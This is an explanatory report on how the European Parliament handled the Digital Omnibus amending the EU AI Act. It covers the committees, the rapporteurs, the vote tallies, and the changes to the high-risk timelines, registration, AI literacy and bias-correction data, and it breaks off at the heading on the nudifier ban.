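# The European Parliament and the Digital Omnibus on AI

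## How the proposal reached Parliament and who handled it

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a European Union regulation that amends the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, and it has been in force since 27 July. It mainly delays the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027 and will now begin in December 2027 and August 2028. It also loosens some smaller duties and adds a ban, which the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Commission described its changes as technical. Opponents said they reopened a political settlement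 in a law that was fifteen months old at the time of the proposal and mostly did not yet apply.

### The high-risk rules

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a short list of practices, imposes disclosure duties on some others (chatbot users, for instance, must be told that they are talking to a machine) and leaves most software unregulated. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and most of these fall on the provider, the party that develops a system or puts it on the market. A provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of the training data and check it for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and supply instructions. It must also design the system so that a person can oversee and stop it, and ensure a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must then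 complete a conformity assessment, which is either a self-check or an examination by an independent body, depending on the system. The deployer, the party that uses the system professionally, has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and, in some cases, assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

An AI system can be high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, so software that ranks job applicants is high-risk whatever technology it uses. A system in a listed field can escape this classification if its provider concludes that it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. Under the original Act, the provider still had to register such a system in an EU database.

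An AI system also counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. For products under Section A of the annex (machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and others), the high-risk rules apply directly. For products under Section B, such as cars, aircraft and trains, the requirements take effect only through the product law.

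The Act applied in stages. By the autumn of 2025, the bans and the obligations for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, were already in effect. The rules for Annex III systems were to follow on 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I systems on 2 August 2027. Providers can show compliance by following harmonised standards, which are European technical norms. A system that conforms to such a standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. But the standards were late, as were many of the national authorities and independent assessment bodies. The European Commission cited these delays as its reason for acting in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

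### What the Commission proposed

The Commission attached nine headings to its main changes. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of Parliament, divides much the same matter into eleven. The proposal would:

- start the high-risk rules six months (Annex III) or twelve months (Annex I) after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support tools were available, and at the latest on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028;
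- turn the duty of providers and deployers to ensure AI literacy among their staff into a task for the Commission and the member states to encourage it;
- drop the database entry for systems in Annex III fields that their providers judge not to be high-risk;
- let providers and deployers of all AI systems and models process sensitive personal data, exceptionally and with safeguards, to detect and correct bias;
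- put the Commission's AI Office in charge of systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and of systems inside very large online platforms and search engines;
- give generative AI systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 February 2027 to mark their output as artificial;
- extend concessions for small and medium-sized firms, such as simpler documentation, to "small mid-caps", the next size up;
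- remove the requirement for a harmonised plan for monitoring systems after sale;
- allow conformity assessment bodies to make a single application for designation;
- widen real-world testing to Section B products, and let the AI Office run an EU-level regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for trying out systems;
- adjust Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 on civil aviation so that more of the aviation rules take account of the high-risk requirements.

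The whole package was urgent because the original rules for Annex III systems would start to apply on 2 August 2026, even if the standards were not ready, unless a new law was in force by then.

### One file for two committees

The Commission could not move the date alone because the proposal followed the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council must approve the same text. Its legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the single-market article that also underlies the AI Act. In Parliament, a committee normally does the detailed work. Its rapporteur drafts a report, shadow rapporteurs follow the file for the other political groups, and the committee votes on the amendments. A plenary vote then gives Parliament its negotiating mandate. Once the Council has its own mandate, negotiators from both institutions meet the Commission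 in closed talks called trilogues. Parliament and the Council must then approve any agreement.

The choice of committee determines who writes the first draft and who negotiates. Five days after the proposal, Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Parliament plans to use same committees on digital changes*, reported that Parliament planned to give each part of the Commission's digital package to the committees that had helped draft the original laws. For the AI Act, these were Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), working together. Two committees challenged the plan in early December, which Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU parliamentary committees challenge process for AI law amendments*, took as a sign that internal disputes could slow the file. By 17 December Parliament had confirmed the original plan, but the dispute had used up some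 weeks of a tight schedule. The political groups still had to choose their negotiators, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *Committees’ dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament*, thought substantive work unlikely before late January.

IMCO and LIBE worked under the joint committee procedure in Rule 59 of Parliament's Rules of Procedure. The two rapporteurs write a single draft, the two chairs preside together, and the members of both committees vote as one body, so neither committee can block the other. A majority has to come from the political groups across the combined membership, so the roll call by group is more useful for understanding the result than a split by committee would be.

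Parliament handled the companion proposal on data, privacy and cybersecurity law separately. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, LIBE shares that file with the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE). LIBE chose the Estonian social democrat Marina Kaljurand as its rapporteur. ITRE chose the Finnish member Aura Salla, which drew protest because she had been a lobbyist for Meta. In Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*, a group of organisations asked Parliament to cancel her appointment. Salla was not a rapporteur for the AI proposal.

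### The negotiators

IMCO appointed Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), Parliament's largest group. LIBE appointed Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal group Renew Europe. Both already sat on the two committees' joint working group on the Act's implementation and enforcement, which McNamara co-chaired. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) reports that Kokalari had been a shadow rapporteur on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. She promised to tackle "unnecessary bureaucracy and contradictory rules". Duball's *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur* quotes a statement in which McNamara accepted that speed mattered but said that "urgency cannot replace evidence, transparency, or accountability". He had earlier said that a delay to parts of the Act was acceptable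 if it was not too long, and when he was appointed he was already raising the possibility of a ban on intimate deepfakes.

Stieffatre's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* lists the shadow rapporteurs in both committees. In IMCO they were Brando Benifei (Socialists and Democrats, S&D), Kim van Sparrentak (Greens), Svenja Hahn (Renew), Leïla Chaibi (The Left), Piotr Müller (European Conservatives and Reformists, ECR) and Virginie Joron of Patriots for Europe (PfE), a group further to the right. In LIBE they were Axel Voss (EPP), Kristian Vigenin (S&D), Markéta Gregorová (Greens), Pernando Barrena Arza (The Left), Jaroslav Bžoch (PfE) and Mary Khan of Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN), a far-right group. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the European transport technology partnership ERTICO, also mentions Assita Kanko for the ECR.

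Benifei had been one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the original AI Act, but he had a secondary role in its revision, while the EPP and Renew led the drafting.

The rapporteurs' draft contained only the points on which Kokalari and McNamara could agree, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*, and the shadow rapporteurs then tabled their own amendments. The committee vote took place on 18 March, eight weeks after the rapporteurs' formal appointment on 21 January.

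### Other committees and declared outside input

Parliament had asked five more committees for an opinion. The budget committee (BUDG) declined on 11 December and the industry committee (ITRE) on 28 January. The culture and education committee (CULT), with Emma Rafowicz as rapporteur, and the legal affairs committee (JURI), with the Green member Sergey Lagodinsky as rapporteur, delivered full opinions with amendments. CULT's included amendments on AI literacy and nudifier systems. The transport committee (TRAN) sent a letter instead. In it, the committee welcomed the changes to aviation law and real-world testing for Section B products, which it considered important for automated vehicles. It also warned against moving jobs and skills out of the EU through remote operation. TRAN adopted the letter on 18 March, the day IMCO and LIBE voted, so the letter can have had little influence on their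 text.

The bodies that the EU consults outside Parliament gave their opinions no earlier. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the resolution that closed the file in June, dates the European Economic and Social Committee's opinion to 18 March as well, the European Central Bank's to 15 April and the Committee of the Regions' to 7 May. The negotiators already had a deal by 7 May.

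Parliament's rules require rapporteurs to declare the interest representatives whose input they used. The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026), the joint text of IMCO and LIBE, lists 27 entries, or 25 without the duplicates. About sixteen are companies or business associations, including Google, Microsoft, IBM, the French model developer Mistral, Orgalim (Europe's technology industries), the European Banking Federation, and groups representing home-appliance makers and Swedish, Czech and French employers. Six are research or campaign organisations: the Ada Lovelace Institute, The Future Society, Access Now, European Digital Rights, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Save the Children. The rest are AI Sweden (a national centre for applied AI), the Irish media regulator and a Norwegian minister. Lagodinsky's separate list for JURI includes OpenAI, Volkswagen,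 Philips, the Mozilla Foundation and the German consumer federation.

Business outnumbers civil society by well over two to one on the rapporteurs' list, but the list is weak evidence of influence. It doesn't give the dates or content of the contacts, and it covers only the preparation of the draft report. Kokalari and McNamara's explanatory statement lists postponement, literacy, sensitive data, notified bodies (the independent assessors), cybersecurity and sandboxes. It mentions neither the ban on nudifier systems nor the removal of Section A from Annex I, two of the largest changes the committees adopted. If those changes came in after the draft, as seems likely, the rapporteurs' list doesn't show who pressed for them.

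### From proposal to law

| Date | Step | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission publishes the proposal | | | |
| 19 January 2026 | Parliament announces the referral to IMCO and LIBE | | | |
| 24 February | JURI adopts its opinion | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| 13 March | Council adopts its negotiating mandate | | | |
| 18 March | IMCO and LIBE adopt the joint report | 101 | 9 | 8 |
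| 26 March | Plenary adopts Parliament's mandate; trilogues open | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| 28 April | Target date for a deal, which the negotiators miss | | | |
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement | | | |
| 2 June | IMCO and LIBE approve the agreement | 93 | 4 | 15 |
| 16 June | Plenary approves the agreement | 423 | 57 | 174 |
| 8 July | Date of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | | | |
| 24 July | Publication in the Official Journal | | | |
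| 27 July | Entry into force | | | |

Parliament and the Council left themselves little time to negotiate. MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026) reported that the first political meeting would take place on the day of the March plenary vote, with a deal due by 28 April. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* recounts that a supposedly final session ended without agreement. After the deal of 7 May, the Council promised in writing to accept Parliament's text if the plenary adopted it unchanged, which avoided a second reading. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records that the regulation was published on 24 July. It entered into force six days before the original high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

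Between the plenary votes in March and June, support fell from 89 to 65 per cent of the members who took part. Votes against barely increased. Most of the drop came from abstentions, which rose from 23 to 174 after the trilogues had changed Parliament's text.

### The roll call of 18 March

The committee vote is the best early record of where the groups stood, because the European Parliament's report prints every name.

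| Group | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 33 | 1 | 0 |
| S&D | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| Renew | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| PfE | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| ECR | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Greens | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| ESN | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The Left | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Non-attached | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The EPP, S&D and Renew supplied 68 of the 118 votes cast, enough to carry the report on their own. The EPP and the three groups to its right supplied 56, just under half. If all their members present had voted together, they would have reached 60, a bare majority, so the right could in theory have passed a report alone, but with almost no room for dissent. The Greens and ESN, which agree on very little, both voted for the text. Their support suggests that the compromise was broad, but it is weaker evidence of agreement on each part, since a member may dislike several amendments and still vote for the whole.

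The Left was the only group to oppose the report. Both its shadow rapporteurs, Barrena Arza and Chaibi, voted against, as did Konstantinos Arvanitis, Damien Carême, Özlem Demirel and Luke Ming Flanagan, but their group colleague Gaetano Pedullà voted in favour. Among the Greens, only David Cormand voted against, while van Sparrentak and IMCO's chair, Anna Cavazzini, voted in favour. No social democrat voted against, but Katarina Barley, Birgit Sippel and Cecilia Strada abstained. Benifei, Hahn, Gregorová and Khan are not listed as voting for, against or abstaining. This is not evidence of dissent, because a substitute can vote in an absent member's place.

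On the right, the ECR Group had the opposite reservation: in *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*, it welcomed the vote but complained that the compromise fell short of what European competitiveness required. Three weeks earlier, in JURI, all three ECR members and all three PfE members had voted against Lagodinsky's opinion, while the one member of The Left had voted for it. The texts and most of the voters were different, and Khan of ESN had also backed the JURI text, so the votes don't show a clear left-right pattern. Still, JURI wanted to move only machinery law out of Section A, whereas IMCO and LIBE moved the entire list, a change likely to win votes on the right and lose them in The Left.

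## Postponing the high-risk rules, and the charge that a settled law was reopened

The most urgent part of the Commission's proposal concerned when the high-risk rules would begin. The original Act set fixed dates. The Commission wanted the dates to depend instead on its own judgement of whether companies had the tools they needed to comply. Parliament and the Council refused to give it that power but agreed to postpone the rules.

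### The Commission's movable start date

Under the European Commission's proposal, the high-risk rules would have applied to Annex III systems six months, and to Annex I systems twelve months, after the Commission adopted a decision confirming that adequate measures to support compliance were available. These measures could be harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself) or Commission guidelines. If the Commission took no decision, or took it late, Annex III systems would still have come under the rules on 2 December 2027, and Annex I systems eight months later, on 2 August 2028.

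The rules for each group of systems would therefore have started to apply on the earlier of two dates, one counted from the decision and one fixed in the law. The decision would have affected the start date only if it came before 2 June 2027 for Annex III systems, or before 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems.

The word "adequate" gave the Commission wide discretion. The text didn't list the standards that had to exist, so the Commission could have treated guidelines as enough. The text also set no deadline for the Commission's decision. A company planning a product for 2027 would have had only six months' notice before the rules applied, or twelve for an Annex I system.

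### Two fixed dates instead

IMCO and LIBE deleted the decision and both periods that ran from it, and kept the two final dates. In the explanatory statement to Parliament's report, Kokalari and McNamara gave "legal certainty and predictability" as the reason. The committees also added a recital asking the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time to avoid further delays. The negotiators kept that request in the final law, but a recital only explains a law and imposes no duty.

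The committees made one small exception to the delay so that companies would not have to wait for guidance as well. They exempted Article 6(5) of the Act, which is in the postponed chapter and requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how to classify high-risk systems.

Niestadt records that the Council had chosen the same two dates on 13 March, five days before the committee vote. The dates were therefore not in dispute when the trilogues opened, and they appear in Article 113 of the AI Act as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

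These dates are also the latest the Commission had offered. Its text set them as an upper limit, and Parliament and the Council made them the rule. Parliament therefore did nothing to shorten this postponement, and it gave up any chance of an earlier start in return for certainty. It probably didn't give up much, because the standards were so late that a decision to start earlier would have had to rest largely on guidelines.

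Business groups disagreed on the choice. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Intel and Meta, asked for these two fixed dates. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the start tied to the standards and official guidance. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted a full year after the standards were in place. The European Economic and Social Committee also supported a link to the standards.

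To compare the three versions, suppose a firm first sells a CV-screening tool to private employers in the EU on 1 September 2027, and that, under the Commission's text, the decision had come on 15 January 2027.

| Version | Rules start for Annex III | Position of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | 2 August 2026 | Must comply from the first sale |
| Commission's text | 15 July 2027 | Must comply from the first sale |
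| Final law | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until its design changes significantly |

If the decision had come on 1 August 2027 instead, the six months would have ended after the final date, so the Commission's text would have given the same result as the final law. A tool first sold in January 2028 has to comply under all three versions.

### Systems already on the market

The exemption in the last row, usually called the grace period, comes from Article 111(2). Under it, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before a cut-off date only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. In the original Act the cut-off was 2 August 2026 for both groups. The amended paragraph refers instead to "the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113". Since Article 113 now gives two dates for the high-risk rules, the natural reading is that each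 group has its own cut-off, sixteen months later than before for Annex III systems and two years later for Annex I systems. IMCO and LIBE tabled no amendment to Article 111(2).

The term "grace period" is misleading for most systems, because the period has no end. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030, unchanged from the original *Article 111*. A CV-screening tool made for private employers can stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design stays the same, though the Act's bans still apply to it.

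A recital in the European Union regulation also clarifies what counts as being on the market. If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service a single unit before the cut-off, every later unit of the same "type and model" is exempt too. A firm that sells one copy of its tool in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies in 2029 without a conformity assessment, but it must comply in full once it significantly changes the design.

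How long the exemption lasts depends on the product, because a significant revision ends it. Developers revise most software often, but a component that a manufacturer builds unchanged into a machine or device for ten years could stay exempt throughout. The rule also gives providers a reason to launch before the cut-off and to avoid redesigning afterwards.

The postponement is therefore partly permanent. A hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original Act but now may never have to. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's assurance in its proposal that the amendments would not affect the scope of the regulated systems. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III did not change, but fewer of the systems in use will have to meet the requirements.

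### A shorter delay for marking AI-generated content

Parliament did shorten the delay to a different rule, on marking AI-generated output. Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output, in machine-readable form, as artificially generated or manipulated. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. For systems already on the market by then, the Commission proposed a further six months, until 2 February 2027, so that providers could add the technology without disrupting the market. The Council kept the six months, but IMCO and LIBE cut them to three, until 2 November 2026. CCIA Europe had asked for twelve.

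The negotiators settled on a four-month exemption ending on 2 December 2026, one month after Parliament's date and two months before the date the Commission and the Council wanted. Unlike the exemption for high-risk systems, it ends on a fixed day for every provider, whether or not the provider has changed its system.

### The charge of reopening

Critics of the omnibus objected both to its content and to amending the law so soon. LIBE held a hearing on both digital omnibus proposals on 26 January 2026. Andrews reports in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* that McNamara told the Commission that many of the changes mirrored requests from large American technology companies. He also questioned whether the governments that wanted a delay really lacked the resources to enforce the Act, or were passing on those companies' demands. He worried more broadly about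 "what precedent this sets" for the EU's ability to regulate, and asked whether EU law would now stand only until powerful lobby groups or powerful states outside the Union questioned its benefit to them.

Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish social democrat who chaired LIBE while Parliament negotiated the original Act, objected to the timing. The Act had taken years to negotiate and did not yet fully apply. He wanted the Commission to produce internal communications showing that the idea of revising the Act had come from inside the Commission, saying there "has to be a record" of the thinking behind it.

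Civil society organisations, trade unions and other advocates had made the same charge before the proposal was published. In a public letter of November 2025, they called for a halt to "any attempts to reopen" the AI Act or the EU's main privacy laws. Niestadt summarises the criticism that followed publication. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued that the proposals went far beyond "targeted modification" and listed the delay among its concerns. Joshua Franco of Amnesty Tech warned that people would have even less protection against harmful AI systems. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its German counterpart LobbyControl called the omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights" and attributed it to the influence of big technology firms.

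Some of these objections concern particular safeguards, and a critic could raise them whenever the Act was amended. The charge of reopening concerns the timing. The original Act was a bargain in which each side accepted things it disliked. If one side can renegotiate before the bargain takes effect, the other side gains nothing from its concessions, and everyone has less reason to compromise in the next negotiation. Niestadt makes a mild version of this argument in her briefing for members, where she notes a risk that simplification "could upset the fragile equilibrium" reached in the first trilogues.

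The evidence on lobbying is suggestive but mixed. CCIA Europe got the fixed dates it wanted, but those dates were already in the Commission's text, and Parliament and the Council both had their own good reason to prefer certainty. On marking, the association asked for more time than the Commission had proposed, but its members got less than the Commission had proposed. The telecoms companies and SMEunited did not get their preferred start dates either. A match between a demand and a law doesn't prove that the demand produced the law, which is presumably why López Aguilar asked for the Commission's records.

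### "Technical" changes without an impact assessment

The Commission published no impact assessment, the study in which it normally compares the options for a new law and their effects. It explained that the amendments were "technical in nature" and served to implement rules "already agreed at political level". It saw no policy options it could meaningfully compare. A staff working document set out the reasoning, the views of those consulted and the expected savings.

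According to Niestadt, the Commission's guidelines require an impact assessment when a proposal is likely to have a major impact and whenever there is a choice between policy options. An agreement between the three institutions adds that, as a general rule, initiatives in the Commission's work programme should have one. The Commission had announced its omnibus proposals in its 2025 work programme. In September 2025, Parliament asked for an impact assessment with every legislative proposal, but its IMCO and LIBE committees later amended and adopted this one without it.

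The claim that there were no options to compare is the weakest part of the Commission's case. Parliament and the Council chose another option when they replaced the movable date with a fixed one. SMEunited, CCIA Europe and the telecoms associations each proposed a different design. The Commission could also have moved the start date without moving the cut-off for existing systems.

Its estimate of the savings also sits awkwardly beside the word "technical". The Commission expected the changes to the AI Act to save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, which Niestadt breaks down as follows:

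| Change | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| Ending the firms' duty to ensure AI literacy | €222.75 million |
| Later start for the high-risk rules | €68 million to €204 million |
| Concessions for small mid-caps | €2.5 million |

The proposal itself gives a slightly different total, between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. The €136 million gap between those figures equals the uncertainty about the later start date.

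More than half of the maximum saving comes from removing the AI literacy duty. That duty had applied since February 2025 and did not depend on any standard, so removing it was a decision about what the law should require. The later start mostly postpones spending, because a firm that spends nothing on compliance in 2027 will have to spend most of the money later, unless its system falls under the exemption. The staff working document also conceded that some compliance costs could be higher than the Commission had estimated when it first proposed the Act. That is a fair reason to look at the law again, but it was also a reason to do a full assessment.

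The Commission's three earlier consultations drew 718 responses, its call for evidence drew 513, and a panel of small and medium-sized firms added 106. The call for evidence closed on 14 October 2025, and the Commission published its proposal five weeks later. In response to the call, several business representatives wanted a new timeline for the high-risk rules, while campaign groups and citizens disputed the need for one. Small and medium-sized firms asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

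### The replies, and the state of the standards

Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general in the Commission's digital department, answered the critics at the January hearing. She said that the changes followed months of consultation and that the Commission had listened to the concerns of European businesses. She also pointed to Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. Her main argument was that the standards companies needed were not ready, and that the EU could either "simply run into this without legal certainty" or deal with the problem before the rules began.

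By March, McNamara was defending the delay himself. In their explanatory statement, he and Kokalari called a postponement "necessary" for the reasons the Commission had given. He had already accepted a limited delay before the hearing, where his objections were to the influence behind the proposal and the precedent it set. Industry groups made the same practical argument for postponement, as did Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, who considered the longer timeline reasonable.

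The record on standards supports them. In May 2023 the Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

The first standard to appear was EN 18286, which covers the quality management system a provider must run. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026, three days after the omnibus entered into force. A published standard takes legal effect under the Act only once the Commission lists it in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the listing to 14 October 2026. As of that month, EN 18286 was the only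 harmonised standard for high-risk systems, and the rest were still in development.

Under the original date, providers of Annex III systems would have had to comply from 2 August 2026 without any harmonised standards to rely on. They could still have done so, because the standards are voluntary and the Act itself sets out the duties. But each firm would have had to work out alone what "suitable" accuracy or adequate human oversight meant, and could have been fined if an authority later disagreed. This burden would have been heaviest for small firms.

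This answers the claim that the delay was only a favour to the technology industry well, but it doesn't answer the complaint about precedent. The standards bodies, the Commission and the member states were responsible for having the system ready. Their lateness became the reason for postponing the protection of job applicants, borrowers and students, who had not caused it. The missing standards also don't explain why the exemption for existing systems had to grow along with the delay, or why the Commission used the same proposal to drop duties that needed no standards. The charge that a settled law was reopened is much stronger against those parts of the package than against the new start dates.

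### The opposite complaint

Other critics thought the law changed too little. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported in July that industry found the EU's deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far. The ECR Group's complaint about competitiveness in March was similar to industry's.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes the fullest version of this argument in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She argues that the AI Act's real fault is overregulation, above all its excessive demands on high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels only gave itself more time.

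If Raposo is right, the omnibus changed the original bargain much less than its opponents feared. The Commission largely agrees with her on the facts. It also maintained that the substantive requirements would stay as they were, though it offered this as reassurance and she sees it as the failure. This is close to true for a new hiring tool launched in 2028, whose provider will face nearly all the duties that the Act laid down in 2024. But if the problem was missing standards and not the requirements themselves, the purpose of the delay was to provide time. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how the standards bodies use it. They have until December 2027 for Annex III systems, and if they miss that date, the Commission cannot postpone the rules again without a new law.

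## Registration, AI literacy, sensitive data and the ban on nudifier systems

The Commission also proposed three changes that had little to do with late standards: ending a registration duty, lifting the obligation to train staff, and letting more companies process sensitive personal data. Parliament restored registration in a lighter form, kept a weaker training duty, and accepted the wider use of sensitive data under tighter conditions. It also added a ban on nudifier systems, which the Commission had not proposed.

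| Provision | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Parliament's mandate | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of Annex III systems that providers judge not high-risk | Required | Dropped | Required, with a shorter entry | Required, with a shorter entry |
| AI literacy of staff | Firms must take measures to ensure a sufficient level | Commission and governments encourage firms | Firms must support its improvement | Firms must support its development |
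| Sensitive data to correct bias | Providers of high-risk systems, if strictly necessary | All providers and deployers, if necessary | All; "strictly necessary" only for providers of high-risk systems | All, if strictly necessary |
| Nudifier systems | No specific ban | No specific ban | Ban, with an exception for effective safeguards | Ban with a more detailed safeguards test, plus a ban covering child sexual abuse material |

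### Registration when providers classify themselves

Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a provider can exempt its own Annex III system from the high-risk rules if the system poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider doesn't need approval for the exemption, but it must document its reasoning, show it to a national authority on request and, under the original Act, register the system in an EU database.

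Registration matters because providers have an interest in concluding that their own systems are not high-risk. A company whose software sorts job applications can avoid all the high-risk duties by calling the sorting "preparatory". An authority can review and overrule that decision, but only if it knows the system exists. Most of the database is also open to the public, so a trade union or a rejected applicant can look the system up. Police and migration systems are listed in a closed section.

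The Commission proposed to delete both the registration duty and the list of information that the provider must enter. It reasoned that registration was a disproportionate burden because these systems pose no significant risk, and that providers would still have to document their assessments. This assumes that providers classify their systems correctly, which the register helps outsiders to check.

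Niestadt records that civil society organisations wrote to the EU's legislators in February 2026 asking them to reinstate registration. The European Economic and Social Committee, which supported most of the proposal, also thought that a provider's classification should not remain purely internal and wanted providers to register or notify the authorities where necessary. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA supported the deletion.

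IMCO and LIBE sided with the critics. Their joint report kept the registration duty but no longer required the entry to include a summary of the provider's grounds for claiming the exemption or a list of member states where the system is available. The provider would still have had to name the condition it relied on, but anyone who doubted the claim would have had to persuade an authority to ask for the file. Parliament and the Council then agreed to keep registration with simplified content. A recital of the final regulation calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", the opposite of the Commission's view in its proposal.

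### AI literacy

Article 4 of the original Act required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. The duty covered every AI system, so it applied both to hospitals and to offices that used a chatbot to draft letters.

The Commission wanted to encourage AI literacy rather than require it, arguing that a single rule did not suit all firms and burdened small ones most. IMCO and LIBE restored the duty on firms in a weaker form. Providers and deployers would have to "take measures to support the improvement of AI literacy", but would not have to guarantee that any individual reached a particular level.

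The final law keeps this formula but replaces "improvement" with "development". Firms must still consider their employees' experience and the people on whom they will use the system. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of member states' representatives, must recommend common objectives.

The original rule was already only a duty to try, because of the words "to their best extent", so the change is smaller than it looks. The final law removes the "sufficient level" that an authority could use to measure the effort. A firm that runs a short, poor course now has a better defence, but doing nothing is still a breach, which it would not have been under the Commission's text. Keeping part of the duty must also reduce the saving that the Commission expected from ending it. Article 4 matters less for high-risk systems,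 because their deployers must in any case assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

The Commission's draft recital called AI literacy a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". The committees deleted those words and the negotiators restored them, so the recital now gives reasons against a duty that the article keeps.

### Sensitive data and the correction of bias

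To check whether its credit model treats ethnic minorities unfairly, a bank needs to know which applicants belong to those minorities. But EU data protection law generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The original AI Act created an exception allowing providers of high-risk systems to process such data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias.

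The Commission moved the exception to a new Article 4a, extended it to deployers and to all other AI systems and models, and dropped the word "strictly". The wider scope is sensible because discrimination also occurs in systems that the Act doesn't classify as high-risk. A recital of the final regulation gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. But the wider scope also lets many more organisations hold data that could do serious harm if leaked or misused. BEUC objected to the extension to all systems, while CCIA Europe welcomed it.

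The EU's data protection authorities took a middle position in their joint opinion 1/2026 of 20 January. The opinion came from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. According to Niestadt, they supported the general aim of the omnibus but asked for strict limits on the use of sensitive data for bias correction. They also opposed the end of registration and the change to AI literacy.

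"Strictly necessary" is a demanding standard in data protection law. An organisation must show that no less intrusive method would work, and must limit how much data it uses, about whom and for how long. The Commission's text already included part of this, because a separate condition rules out sensitive data if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be enough. But the 2024 Act contained the word "strictly", and a court might have read its removal as a deliberate lowering of the standard.

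IMCO and LIBE restored the word "strictly" for providers of high-risk systems. For everyone else, the article in their report used only "necessary", although the recital used "strictly necessary". The legal affairs committee, JURI, had asked for the strict standard in both cases. The negotiators applied it to both in the final article, which is therefore stricter on this point than Parliament's mandate.

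Under the final law, the organisation must also pseudonymise and secure the data, control and document access, keep the data from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. Providers and deployers outside the original exception can use the data only to look for bias likely to harm health and safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination, though Article 4a does not oblige them to look for it. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could make it hard to give the data to an outside auditor.

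### The ban on nudifier systems

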